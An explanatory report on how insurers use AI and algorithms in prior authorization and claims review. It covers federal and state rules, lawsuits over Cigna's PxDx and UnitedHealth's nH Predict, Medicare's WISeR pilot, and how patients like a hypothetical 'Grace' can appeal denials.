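Prior authorization usually begins at the clinic, where staff fill in a form with codes for the diagnosis and the scan and attach the doctor's note. The insurer checks that Grace is a member and that the request is complete. It usually can't open her medical record, so it depends on what the clinic sends. Stanford Health Policy's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care* (2026) points out that non-clinical staff often prepare this material. If they leave out the page that mentions breast cancer, the insurer won't know about it.

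Software then compares the request with the insurer's coverage rules. Older software follows a decision tree, which could apply the six-week rule for back pain that Grace's insurer uses. Newer software can also extract facts from a written note or predict the insurer's decision from its past decisions. Grace has had pain for about a month and has no nerve damage, so a decision tree that doesn't check for past cancer won't approve her scan.

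If a request meets the rules, the software can approve it within seconds without human review. Otherwise it goes into a queue, typically for a nurse, who can approve it but can't refuse it on medical grounds. The nurse passes doubtful cases to a physician, perhaps with an AI-drafted summary. The physician can approve the scan, ask for more information, speak to Grace's doctor or refuse. The insurer then sends Grace and the clinic a notice, which should give the reason for any refusal and explain how to appeal.

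The number of insurers that use AI in coverage decisions is uncertain. *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 National Association of Insurance Commissioners survey of large health insurers, in which 37% reported using AI for prior authorization and 44% for deciding claims. The National Health Law Program's *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform* cites a survey in which about three in four plans used AI to approve requests, while 8–12% used it to support denials. The two surveys probably counted different things. Patients and doctors often can't tell whether an insurer used AI, since fewer than a quarter of insurers tell providers when they have.

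### Whether AI "never denies care"

In July 2026, UnitedHealth's chief financial officer, Wayne DeVeydt, told reporters that AI does not determine whether the company approves or denies care. Cigna and Aetna have made similar statements, according to TechTarget's *Payers say AI doesn't deny care. The truth is more complex*. Stacie Sutter of Ensemble Health Partners says this is technically true but that technology determines which cases enter the "denial risk pathway". Her company handles billing for hospitals and doctors, who want fewer denials, but others can check her argument independently.

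Suppose 1,000 patients send requests that all meet the insurer's criteria. The software approves 800 at once and sends the other 200 to human reviewers, who wrongly refuse 20 of them. A person signed each refusal, so the insurer can truthfully say that AI denied nobody. But the software exposed those 200 patients to a risk that the other 800 never faced. If it chose them because their doctors write untidy notes or they have unusual conditions, only patients in those groups are wrongly refused.

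Sutter's point doesn't show that routing makes patients worse off overall. If the same reviewers had read all 1,000 requests, they would have wrongly refused 100. Automatic approval prevents 80 of those refusals and gives most patients a faster answer. It is also a reasonable default because most requests deserve approval. Stanford Health Policy reports that Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to traditional Medicare, approved more than 93% of prior authorization requests from 2019 to 2023.

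The benefit could disappear if insurers require more reviews because each one is cheaper, a fear that Mello and colleagues describe. An insurer that required prior authorization for five times as many treatments would be back to 100 wrongful refusals.

Routing can also affect reviewers' judgment. A physician who sees only the cases that software declined to approve may assume that something is wrong with each of them. Mello and colleagues worry that AI-written summaries give reviewers a preconceived idea of the right answer. A summary of Grace's file might accurately read "one month of back pain, no neurological signs" but omit the breast cancer recorded on page four. Most physicians would refuse the scan unless they found the cancer in the file themselves.

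A model trained on the insurer's past decisions learns to treat old refusals as correct. If the insurer has wrongly refused early scans for years and few patients appealed, the model will recommend refusing Grace's scan too.

Mello and colleagues want insurers to attest that they use AI only to approve straightforward requests, and that a medical professional assesses the complex ones without an AI summary or recommendation. This would protect Grace, although Mello and colleagues acknowledge that it would save insurers less time. Sutter wants insurers to publish approval, denial and reversal rates separately for the requests that software routes to reviewers and for the rest. Her proposal would do more to test the insurers' claims, since the public would have to take their word for an attestation. Mello complains that insurers say they are vilified unfairly but haven't shared the information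 that would prove it.

### What federal rules require

Medicare Advantage plans face the most specific federal rules. Under regulations from 2023 and guidance from 2024, a plan can't use software that ignores a patient's individual circumstances to decide whether care is medically necessary, and a health care professional must review any denial based on medical necessity. If software predicts that patients recovering from a broken hip can leave a nursing home after 16 days, the plan can't stop paying on day 17 for that reason alone. It has to consider the individual patient's condition, such as whether she can walk to the bathroom.

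These rules require more than a signature, because they cover both what the decision must rest on and who must review it. But Mello and colleagues note that plans aren't required to have a process for making sure they meet the standards. According to KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), the federal government also proposed rules in 2024 on bias in these plans' use of AI, but the Trump administration did not finalise them.

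Medicaid, the public programme for people with low incomes, has an older and vaguer rule. If a private company manages a patient's Medicaid coverage, "an individual" with appropriate expertise must make any decision to deny a service. That seems to rule out a denial by software alone, but the rule doesn't mention AI or specify how much the individual may rely on a recommendation. States can address some of these gaps in their contracts with the companies, for example by requiring them to disclose their use of AI.

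The Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA) entitles members of employer health plans to a "full and fair" review of their claims. KFF reports that no regulation or guidance has yet explained what this means for AI. The Labor Department's claims rules require a plan to consult a health professional when a member appeals a denial based on medical judgment. A patient who doesn't appeal may therefore never have a clinician review the claim, unless the plan's terms or another law requires it.

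ERISA also requires employers to act in their members' interest and to monitor the companies they hire. An employer could in principle breach this duty by ignoring signs that its administrator's software was refusing valid claims. But KFF says that courts and regulators have rarely applied the duty to health plans, and that members who have sued their employers over it have not succeeded so far.

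### What state laws add

States have moved faster than the federal government. RISE Health's *AI health insurance laws* (2026) counts seven states that passed laws on AI in coverage decisions in 2026, bringing the total to more than a dozen. The table compares seven laws, including some passed before 2026. Most apply to decisions about medical necessity.

| Law | Who must decide on a denial | What AI may do | Disclosure of AI use | Audit powers | Start |
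|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120 | A licensed physician or other competent licensed professional | Assist, using the patient's own clinical information | In the insurer's written review policies | Regulators can inspect the tool | January 2025 |
| Illinois | A clinical peer | Assist, but not deny by itself | – | – | In force |
| Texas SB 815 | A person, since software may not make a denial even partly | Administrative support and fraud detection | – | The insurance commissioner can inspect at any time | September 2025 |
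| Arizona HB 2175 | A medical director using independent medical judgment | Supply a recommendation, if the director doesn't rely on it alone | – | – | July 2026 |
| Iowa HF 2635 | A qualified reviewer or clinical peer | Carry out the initial review | Denials must name the criteria used | – | July 2026 |
| Georgia SB 444 | A licensed provider, after a review involving a clinical peer | Automate tasks and take part in decisions | No duty to tell patients or providers | – | January 2027 |
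| Utah SB 319 | A reviewer using independent medical judgment | Assist | To the state, providers, patients and the public | – | January 2027 |

A dash means the summaries by KFF, RISE Health and the trade press mention no provision specific to AI. Insurance regulators still have their general powers. At least 25 states have also issued guidance, based on a model bulletin from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, under which regulators can ask insurers how they test and use AI.

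California also requires insurers to periodically review their tools and revise them for accuracy. Washington's SB 5395, in force since June 2026, combines several of these approaches. Only a licensed health professional may deny a request as medically unnecessary, and the state can audit the software, according to PYMNTS's *States Expand Guardrails on AI Use in Health Insurance Decisions*, which relays an analysis by the law firm Sheppard Mullin.

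### Which laws a quick signature would satisfy

Suppose that the software recommends refusing Grace's MRI, and the insurer's physician signs after two seconds without opening her file.

In Iowa, the insurer would have a good defence. The law bars AI as the "sole basis" for a denial, and the insurer could argue that the physician's decision was a basis too. Illinois's law has a similar weakness, because it requires a clinical peer to make the decision but bans only the sole use of an automated process.

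Georgia's law is a little stronger. A lawyer for Grace could argue that a two-second review doesn't meet its requirements. The law also bars AI from superseding the clinical peer's judgment, but this helps only if the peer disagrees with the software.

Utah and Arizona require independent medical judgment, which the physician hasn't exercised if she knows nothing about Grace except the AI's recommendation. She also wouldn't meet the requirements in California and Washington, where the reviewer must consider the patient's clinical history, individual circumstances and own doctor's recommendation. A duty to consider particular things is probably easier to enforce than a duty to be independent, because an inspector knows what to look for.

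Texas has the strictest wording, which bars an automated system from making a denial "wholly or partly". But it allows software to give administrative support, and the line between supporting a decision and partly making it is unclear. If an AI summary omits Grace's cancer and the physician refuses the scan as a result, the software has arguably made part of the decision, though the insurer would call the summary administrative support.

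The stricter duties matter only if somebody can tell when a reviewer has ignored them. Review time is as unreliable a guide here as in hospitals. But insurers' systems can record whether a physician opened the patient's clinical records, and a physician who never opened them can't have considered them. Regulators with audit powers could start by asking for the share of denials in which the reviewer opened the records.

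The Iowa and Washington laws restrict the use of AI to *delay* care as well as to deny it, which could matter for routing. If software alone sends Grace's request to a queue that takes two weeks, she could argue that AI was the only basis for the delay. That argument may fail in Iowa, which expressly allows AI to carry out the initial review, but an insurer with a slow queue would have reason to worry.

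### Patients and denials that the laws miss

State laws don't apply to most workers with employer coverage. Many employers pay their employees' medical bills themselves and hire an insurer only to run the plan, an arrangement called self-insurance. ERISA exempts these plans from most state insurance law, and KFF thinks it would probably override state rules on AI in claims review. If Grace lived in Iowa, HF 2635 would apply to her request if her employer bought ordinary insurance, but probably not if it self-insured, even if the same company handled the request with the same software. She might not be able to tell from her membership card which kind of plan she has.

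State insurance laws generally don't apply to Medicare Advantage plans either, but those plans at least have federal rules of their own.

Administrative denials are another gap. Most of the state laws cover judgments about medical necessity, so they may not apply if an insurer refuses a scan because the plan excludes it or a form is incomplete. Some of these decisions are simple enough to leave to software, such as establishing that Grace's membership ended in March. But "insufficient documentation" can mean anything from a missing signature to a judgment that her doctor hasn't shown why she needs the scan. An insurer could avoid clinical review by classifying that judgment as administrative, even though it is a medical one.

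A few states have begun to regulate decisions about payment as well. Illinois has passed a law against automated downcoding, in which an insurer pays for a cheaper service than the one the doctor billed. According to Becker's Payer Issues' *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (2026), software may flag a bill, but a person must make or review every decision to reduce it. The law takes effect in January 2028 and excludes self-insured plans. Indiana's law, in force since July 2026, bars AI as the sole basis for downcoding. Maryland requires insurers to report their adverse decisions every quarter, and the insurance commissioner can investigate a significant rise without proving what software did.

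Federal law might also displace the state rules. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order creating a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws. The National Health Law Program, which advocates for low-income patients, points out that the order can't override state law by itself. Congress dropped a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation in 2025, but the administration has since asked it to override "cumbersome" state AI laws while leaving states free to enforce general laws on fraud and consumer protection. KFF says it is unclear whether state rules on insurers' use of AI would survive such a law. The National Health Law Program feared that the threat alone would lead states to retreat. The seven laws passed in 2026 suggest that many did not, though there is no way to count the bills that legislators weakened or never introduced.

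### Three disputes over automated denials

The best-known allegation concerns PxDx, a Cigna system that compares the procedure on a bill with the patient's diagnosis and flags pairs that don't match the company's rules. In March 2023, reporters at ProPublica and The Capitol Forum wrote that Cigna's doctors had used it to deny more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

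Those figures come from internal company records obtained by journalists, not from a court. Cigna disputes the account, saying that PxDx is a simple sorting tool and not AI, and that the reviews take place after treatment, so they don't stop anyone from getting care. A patient may still have to pay the bill. If the average is right, the doctors can't have read the patients' records, but some denials may have been correct because the billed tests fell outside the plan.

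Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. In March 2025, a federal judge dismissed some of their claims and allowed others to continue. At that stage a judge decides whether the allegations, if true, would justify a claim, so the ruling doesn't confirm them.

The second dispute is about nH Predict, which estimates how long a patient will need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. Families of Medicare Advantage members sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota in November 2023. They allege that the company used the tool's predictions to cut off payment against the advice of patients' own doctors, and that it knew the predictions were often wrong. UnitedHealth says the tool only helps guide care and doesn't make coverage decisions.

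A prediction of this kind can easily miss something important, such as who could help a patient at home. Stanford Health Policy notes that tools for judging when patients can safely leave rehabilitation rarely have that information. This is a reason to investigate the denials, but it isn't evidence that UnitedHealth made them improperly. In February 2025, the judge dismissed most of the claims but let those for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith continue. An order in March 2026 concerned discovery, the stage at which the two sides exchange evidence. That evidence could show how often staff departed from the predictions and what happened to staff who did, but the order doesn't decide who is right. In May 2026, KFF reported that the class actions over algorithms in claims denials were still moving through the courts.

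In the third dispute, the Labor Department accused a large company that administers employer plans of automatically denying claims in bulk, without assessing whether each patient's care was medically necessary. KFF doesn't name the company, but its description matches the department's 2023 suit against UMR, a UnitedHealth subsidiary. The parties settled and created a fund to compensate members for improperly denied claims. The settlement doesn't establish that the company broke the law, and the automation may not have been AI. Still, the case suggests that ERISA's general duties can be useful against automatic denials even without a rule about AI, at least when the government brings the claim.

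PxDx and the Labor Department's case also show that a law restricting only "artificial intelligence" might not cover a program that matches codes against a list. Georgia's law avoids this problem by including other software tools, and the Illinois law refers to any "algorithmic automated process".

### Medicare's own experiment

Traditional Medicare has rarely required prior authorization. Since January 2026, the WISeR pilot has introduced it in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington for services including steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds. A different technology company reviews requests in each state. The pilot is due to run until the end of 2031.

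The government has a reasonable case for checking some of these services. KFF found that they cost traditional Medicare $12.3 billion in 2024, according to Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*. Skin substitutes accounted for $10.3 billion of that, and Medicare's average spending per use had risen from about $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200.

Doctors can skip the request, but Medicare then holds their bill until the contractor has reviewed the records, according to CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026). The doctor or hospital therefore risks not being paid for treatment already given. If a doctor does ask first, the contractor should normally answer within three days, or two if waiting could endanger the patient.

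A clinician must review every refusal and "confirm" that the request doesn't meet Medicare's criteria. This wording suggests that the clinician often starts from a proposed refusal, which is when automation bias is most likely to matter. Contractors can also dismiss requests with missing or invalid details, such as a wrong Medicare number, and nobody reviews those requests for medical necessity.

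### What the contractors earn

CMS pays the contractors a share of what their refusals save. For each refusal that stands, CMS takes the average Medicare spending on that service in the area and subtracts a discount for savings that Medicare was already making. The contractor gets 25% of the remainder, multiplied by a quality factor of 90%, 95% or 100%.

If a service costs Medicare $2,000 on average and the discount is 10%, the contractor earns 25% of $1,800, or $450, for refusing it. With the worst possible quality score, the contractor earns $405. It earns nothing for an approval. *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used*, published by HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter that campaigns against WISeR, reports that CMS's actuary warned that contractors had "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible".

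CMS has built in some protection. The contractor loses the $450 if the doctor resubmits the request within 120 days and gets it approved, or if an appeal later succeeds. The contractor also pays for reviewing every resubmission and can't earn a second fee for the same patient and service. If CMS audits find inaccurate decisions, the agency can withhold payment or remove a contractor from the programme.

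These measures work well against wrongful refusals that doctors contest, but do much less about the others. If doctors successfully challenge 60% of wrongful refusals, the contractor still earns an average of $180 per wrongful refusal, before costs. Its income depends heavily on how often doctors and patients give up, and only the audits can correct for that. A flat fee for each review, whatever the outcome, would remove the reward for refusing.

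CMS also plans to exempt doctors and hospitals if contractors approve at least 90% of their requests, with a minimum of ten requests. That would spare reliable providers a lot of paperwork, but ten requests are too few to identify them well. A provider whose requests deserve approval only 80% of the time would have about a 38% chance of getting at least nine of ten approved.

### What happened in the first ten months

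Official results are scarce. In a June 2026 letter, House Democrats complained that CMS had not released comprehensive data on the pilot (Office of Rep. DelBene, 2026). Much of the public information comes from records that the digital rights group EFF obtained by suing the agency.

Those records include letters in which CMS confronted four of the six contractors between January and March. Hanson (2026) reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that 459 requests in New Jersey were waiting for a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days. The Arizona contractor had sent no decision letters. CMS told Virtix Health, the contractor in Washington, that its "denial patterns" raised questions about whether it was following the programme's guidance. The New Jersey and Arizona companies blamed a rushed start and said they had largely fixed the problems. The letters show that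 CMS was supervising its contractors, but not whether any patient lost needed care.

Approval rates are available for three states, from very different kinds of sources. Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* cites The Washington Post's figures for Texas. HEALTH CARE un-covered gives a figure for Washington State from the Center for Health & Democracy Education Fund, an advocacy group that wants to end the pilot. The Ohio figure in the Ohio State Medical Association's *CMS WISeR Program* (2026) comes from the contractor itself.

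| State and contractor | Share approved | Period | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, Cohere Health | About 62% at first, 84% after physician review | Early 2026 | Newspaper |
| Washington, Virtix Health | 47% | To 30 March 2026 | Advocacy group |
| Ohio, Innovaccer | About 80% | May to August 2026 | The contractor |

In Texas, 38 of every 100 requests were not approved at first, and physicians then approved 22 of those 38. If these figures are right, the physicians did much more than sign off on the first decision, and the first stage made patients wait longer for many requests that deserved approval.

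Ohio's 80% approval rate must exclude the 22% of cases that the contractor, Innovaccer, dismissed, since the two add up to more than 100%. Innovaccer was also still waiting for medical records in about 15% of its 45,000 cases. If the 80% applies to the remaining cases, Innovaccer refused about 5,700 requests and bills. Earlier figures from Ohio couldn't show how well the AI or its reviewers performed, because EFF found that Innovaccer had told CMS it would automatically approve every request until its software was ready.

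Washington's rate is much lower than the other two. Patients and services may differ between states, and the Washington figure covers only the troubled first months. But Medicare's national coverage rules apply in every state, so the large gap suggests that the result may depend partly on which company reviews the request. EFF also says that two contractors alone refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that Virtix refused more than it approved.

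The best independent evidence is a research letter by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett, published in *JAMA* in October 2026. They compared the six states with the rest of the country before and after the pilot began. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports that in the first six months, steroid injections for back pain fell by 15.0% relative to other states, and the other services on the list fell by 19.5%. Services that CMS had planned to include but left out showed no real drop, according to Money Talks News' *Medicare Made Doctors Ask an AI Gatekeeper First*. The approval requirement therefore probably caused the fall.

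It doesn't show that the contractors stopped the right treatments. Neprash says the researchers can't yet tell whether the missing care was "wasteful or necessary". Some of that care may only have been delayed. The gap for back injections shrank from about 21% in the first three months to about 9% in the next three, as one would expect if contractors were clearing a backlog, although doctors may also have learned how to write successful requests. The other services barely recovered. A blind review by outside clinicians, like the one suggested for Utah's prescription pilot, would help show whether the refusals were right.

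Critics quoted in TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* argue that busy clinicians will defer to the software, so their involvement isn't a sufficient safeguard. The Texas figures are evidence against this as a general claim, but Washington's clinicians may work very differently. CMS has not published how often each contractor's clinicians overrule a proposed denial. That figure would be simple to collect and more useful than the approval rate.

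The pilot's future is uncertain. In May 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, concluded that the document launching WISeR "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over certain claims to the companies, and that CMS should have submitted it to Congress first. In July, the Senate voted 50–46 against taking up a resolution to repeal it. A House committee approved a spending bill that would have cut off the pilot's funding, but the bill stalled, and Congress instead passed a temporary law that keeps WISeR running until at least 11 December. In 2025, CMS listed cancer treatment and MRI scans among the services it might add later, but the official in charge said in June 2026 that the agency was not considering any changes to the list.

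## How patients appeal a coverage denial

If the insurer's physician overlooks the breast cancer in Grace's file and refuses to cover her MRI, Grace can appeal to the insurer and then to an outside reviewer. Few patients appeal, but those who do often win.

### From the denial letter to an outside reviewer

Grace has coverage through her employer. Her denial letter cites the six-week rule for back pain but doesn't mention cancer, which suggests that the reviewer didn't know about it.

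Grace's doctor's office should first check whether it left something out of the request, because it may be able to correct and resubmit the request without an appeal. Los Angeles Times' *Patients who fight health insurance denials often win* (2026) describes a large Illinois practice where about 60% of the denials overturned on appeal had resulted from administrative errors such as missing records. Some plans also let the doctor discuss the case with the plan's medical reviewer, which is called a peer-to-peer review. However, Common Dreams' *Advocates Call for End of Deadly Tactic Used by For-Profit Health Insurers* cites an American Medical Association survey in which only 16% of physicians who took part in such reviews said the "peer" was often or always qualified. Grace should track the appeal deadline in the meantime, because a phone call doesn't normally extend it.

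Grace's next step is to ask for the file. An employer plan must give her free copies of the documents relevant to her claim, including any internal rule or guideline the plan relied on. The file may show what went wrong. If the page that mentions her cancer is there, the insurer missed it, and if not, the clinic probably never sent it.

She then files an internal appeal, with a letter from her doctor and the notes that support it. According to Money Talks News' *Mark Cuban Says Big-Company CEOs Let Health Plans Deny Workers’ Care*, employer plans must allow at least 180 days to appeal. They generally have 30 days to decide about care the patient hasn't received yet and 60 days about care she has. Under the Labor Department's rules, whoever decides the appeal can't be the person who refused the request or their subordinate, and can't simply defer to the first decision. Any health professional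 the plan consults on a medical question must also be new to the case. All of these people may still work for the insurer. Other private plans follow similar rules.

If waiting could seriously jeopardise Grace's health, she can make an urgent appeal, which the plan must decide within 72 hours. An employer plan must treat the case as urgent if a doctor who knows her condition says it is. Possible cancer in the spine is a good reason to ask the doctor to say so.

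If the plan upholds its refusal, Grace generally has four months to request an external review. An independent organisation reviews the case afresh and decides within 45 days, or within 72 hours if the case is urgent. In an urgent case, she can usually request the external review at the same time as the internal appeal. The insurer must accept the decision. But some older employer plans are exempt, and the federal rules mainly cover disputes that involve medical judgment. A patient disputing whether her membership had ended would probably have to challenge the insurer another way.

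### The five levels in Medicare Advantage

Members of Medicare Advantage plans have a separate system. The table gives the time limits for care that the patient hasn't received yet.

| Level | Who decides | Time to file | Time to decide | Must the decision-maker be new to the case? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reconsideration | The plan | 65 days from the date of the notice | 30 days, or 72 hours if urgent | Yes, and a physician with suitable expertise if the dispute is about medical necessity |
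| 2. Independent review | A company that works for Medicare | None needed, since the plan forwards the case | 30 days, or 72 hours if urgent | Yes |
| 3. Hearing | A federal administrative law judge or attorney adjudicator | 60 days | No fixed limit | Yes |
| 4. Medicare Appeals Council | Federal appeals officials | 60 days | No fixed limit | Yes |
| 5. Federal court | A judge | 60 days | No fixed limit | Yes |

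The care in dispute must also be worth a minimum amount at the third and fifth levels, roughly $200 and $2,000 in 2026.

If the plan upholds any part of its refusal, it must automatically send these patients' cases to the independent reviewer for the second level of appeal. Members of marketplace plans, which people buy under the Affordable Care Act, have to request an external review themselves.

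A patient whose plan is about to stop paying for a nursing home stay can also use a faster appeal. The plan must warn her at least two days ahead. If she appeals by noon on the day before coverage ends, an independent organisation normally decides within a day or so of getting the records. The short timetable protects her from a large bill, but it gives someone recovering from a broken hip very little time to act.

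### When a WISeR contractor refuses

Under WISeR, a doctor can resubmit a refused request, but neither the doctor nor the patient can appeal the refusal, because CMS doesn't count it as a decision on a claim. Before either can appeal, the doctor has to provide the treatment and bill Medicare. Once Medicare denies the claim, the patient or doctor has 120 days to appeal.

A Medicare claims contractor decides the first appeal, using someone who wasn't involved in the refusal. A separate independent contractor decides the second. Each normally has 60 days to decide, and the later levels are much the same as in Medicare Advantage. A clinic might give a steroid injection and risk not being paid, but few hospitals would implant an expensive nerve stimulator in the hope of winning an appeal later. The doctor may also ask the patient to agree in writing to pay if Medicare doesn't.

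In traditional Medicare's older prior authorization programmes, patients and providers appealed 6.4% of refusals in 2022 and won 28.7% of those first-level appeals, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). They won 63.9% of appeals for medical equipment but only 22.2% for certain hospital outpatient services. Results under WISeR could be quite different because it covers mostly different services and pays its contractors to refuse requests.

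### What Grace can find out about the software

In principle, Grace has a broad right to her file. It covers documents the plan considered or generated while making its decision, even if it didn't rely on them. That arguably includes an AI summary of her records or a score, and she should ask for both explicitly, since the insurer may not mention them. Mello and colleagues report that only half of insurers have a process for deciding when to tell patients they have used AI.

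Grace is less likely to learn why the software sent her request to a reviewer instead of approving it. According to TechTarget, insurers often say this information is proprietary, and the criteria can change. Some secrecy is defensible, because a clinic that knew which phrases led to automatic approval could put them in every request. But this doesn't justify withholding a summary of Grace's own records from her.

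Lawsuits can uncover more, but they are too slow for a patient who needs a scan this month. More than two years after families sued UnitedHealth over nH Predict, a judge ordered the company to hand over documents about its internal AI review board, along with performance and pay records for its medical directors (Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*).

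### Winning without explaining the error

The question in Grace's appeal is whether her plan covers an MRI for someone in her condition. Her doctor can explain why her history of breast cancer makes the scan necessary, and the reviewer can approve it for that reason. She can win without knowing what the software did, because the result is the same whether an AI summary left out the cancer, a nurse skipped the page or the clinic forgot to send it.

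The reversal helps Grace but not the next patient. An external reviewer rules on one patient's care and doesn't inspect the insurer's software. If an AI summary was at fault and nobody investigates, the software will keep leaving old cancers out of its summaries, and each affected patient will have to appeal separately. Insurers could also help patients who never appealed by recording the cause of each reversal and searching for other refusals with the same cause. Regulators could require insurers to do this.

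### How often appeals succeed

The widely quoted reversal rate of nearly 82% in Medicare Advantage is from 2023. The rate for 2024 was 80.7%. The first figures for 2025 are now available under a new federal reporting rule, and they come from KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026). Most of the marketplace figures for 2024 come from KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026).

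| Type of decision | Number that patients could appeal | Share appealed | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, prior authorization, 2024 | 4.1 million | 11.5% | 80.7%, including partial reversals |
| Medicare Advantage, prior authorization, 2025 | – | – | 67% |
| Medicaid managed care, prior authorization, 2025 | – | – | 47% |
| Marketplace plans, prior authorization, 2025 | – | – | 43% |
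| Marketplace plans, in-network bills after treatment, 2024 | About 85 million | Under 1% | 34% |
| Marketplace plans, external review, 2024 | At least 165,863 upheld internal appeals | About 4% | Unknown |

The 2025 rows cover non-urgent requests to the largest insurers, which don't have to publish how many denials they issued or how many appeals they received. Employer plans, which cover most working-age Americans, don't have to report any of this. Marketplace members filed at least 5,881 appeals for external review in 2024, but the government withholds small numbers, so KFF couldn't calculate how many succeeded.

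The share of appealed denials that Medicare Advantage insurers reversed fell from 80.7% in 2024 to 67% in 2025, but the two figures were calculated differently, so the drop doesn't show that insurers became stricter on appeal. The 2024 figure counts every appeal equally, while KFF's 2025 figure averages the rates of the six largest insurers, weighted by membership. Kaiser Permanente's members appealed only 1.6% of denials in 2024, so its decisions hardly affected that year's figure. Kaiser counts for more in the 2025 average, and it reversed only 40% of appealed denials, while Centene reversed more than 90%.

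### What 80 reversals out of 100 can show

Suppose an insurer issues 1,000 denials, patients appeal 100 of them, and the insurer reverses 80. The insurer has reversed 80% of the appealed denials but only 8% of all its denials. At least 8% were therefore wrong by the standard of whoever decided the appeals. The insurer upheld another 2% on appeal, and nobody has reconsidered the remaining 90%.

Between 8% and 98% of the denials were wrong, depending on how many of the 900 unappealed ones were mistaken. The true figure is probably somewhere in between. Patients and doctors may mostly appeal when they have a strong case. If only 20% of the 900 would succeed on appeal, the total would be 260, or 26% of all denials. But some people with strong cases are too ill to appeal, so the 900 could include many serious mistakes. The only good way to find out is to have independent clinicians review a random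 sample of them.

Not all of the 80 reversals mean that the first reviewer made a mistake. If 60% resulted from administrative errors, as at the Illinois practice, the insurer may have made a reasonable decision in some of those 48 cases based on the paperwork it had. A Medicare Advantage plan may also reverse a denial to keep the case from going to the independent reviewer. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) notes that a loss at that stage hurts the plan's star rating, a public measure of its quality.

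None of these figures measures an algorithm's error rate. Suppose software assessed 10,000 requests, approved 8,800 and sent 1,200 to human reviewers, who refused 1,000. If patients appealed 100 of those refusals, the appeals would cover only 100 of the 10,000 requests. Calculating the software's error rate would require checking its approvals as well as the cases it sent for review, and separating its mistakes from the reviewers'.

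The same problem affects the best-known number in the nH Predict lawsuit. The plaintiffs allege that the tool has a 90% error rate, which DistilINFO explains as the share of appealed denials that are reversed. If patients appealed 100 of every 1,000 denials and won 90, this would show that at least 9% of the denials were wrong, but not how accurate nH Predict is. A proper test would compare the length of care it predicts with how long patients needed care. But the plaintiffs may not need an error rate to win their claim for breach of contract.

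Better evidence exists for a related set of decisions. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, a report by the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), examined requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024. Patients and providers appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of those, so at least 17% of all the denials were wrong by the insurers' own standard. For denials issued by naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary that developed nH Predict, the reversal rate on appeal was 97%.

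These figures cover admission, not length of stay, and 820 of every 1,000 denials were not appealed. Still, the high reversal rate suggests that the first reviews were not careful. If they had been, patients would have had to be remarkably good at picking winning cases to succeed 95% of the time. That same month, patients won only 36% of their appeals for long-term hospital care and 43% for inpatient rehabilitation. The inspector general concluded that some patients had initially been refused medically necessary nursing care, and was concerned about the denials that nobody had appealed.

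### Why so few people appeal

Many patients don't know they can appeal a coverage denial. In a 2023 KFF survey, only 40% of consumers believed they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert, and 51% weren't sure. Among people with marketplace plans, 34% knew they had this right. Stanford Health Policy notes that confusing explanations in denial letters discourage appeals, and some patients may get no letter at all. Hannah Garden-Monheit, whose father needed rehabilitation after losing a leg to cancer, told Common Dreams that she twice learned of a denial only by calling UnitedHealthcare, and the family eventually gave up.

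Illness makes it harder to appeal. A patient who has just left intensive care may not be able to request a file or understand a coverage rule, and a relative who could do it may be busy looking after her. Refusals delayed post-acute care by an average of five or six days in the inspector general's studies. Many people can't wait that long in a hospital bed, so they go home without the care.

Patients generally don't have to pay to file an appeal, but waiting for a decision can be expensive. Many Medicare Advantage members owe a daily charge while they remain in hospital. Patients who pay for treatment themselves during the appeal may never get the money back.

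Doctors can appeal for their patients, but they are short of time too. Becker's ASC's *Prior authorization by the numbers* cites a survey in which only 20% of physicians said they always appeal a denial. About two-thirds said they don't appeal if they expect to lose, and more than half said they don't if they lack the time or staff. This could disadvantage patients with unusual conditions, because their doctors have less experience of which appeals succeed.

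### AI-drafted appeals

AI can take over much of this paperwork. A typical tool drafts an appeal letter from the patient's medical information, plan documents and clinical guidelines. Some services charge patients and others are free. Tools for clinics can also predict which denials the insurer is most likely to reverse. This saves staff time, but if the predictions are based on the insurer's past behaviour, clinics may stop appealing the kinds of denials it rarely reverses, including wrongful ones.

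AI can help patients write impressive appeal letters. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *When Insurance Says No, Some Patients Are Going Straight to the Top* describes an eleven-page appeal that a man with spinal cord damage wrote with the help of Claimable, an AI-assisted service. In it, he asks for the complete claim file, a decision within 72 hours, and a named specialist who had no part in the original denial. Patients could find these rights without AI, but it would take most people many hours.

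The evidence that such tools work is mostly anecdotal. The Los Angeles Times article describes Amy Smith, a 57-year-old teacher with bile duct cancer whose insurer refused a liver transplant several times. She appealed with Claimable's help, won, and received her new liver in May 2026. Her case shows that an AI-assisted appeal can succeed, but she might also have won without the software. Mello and colleagues say there is still little concrete evidence on how well AI tools work in insurance.

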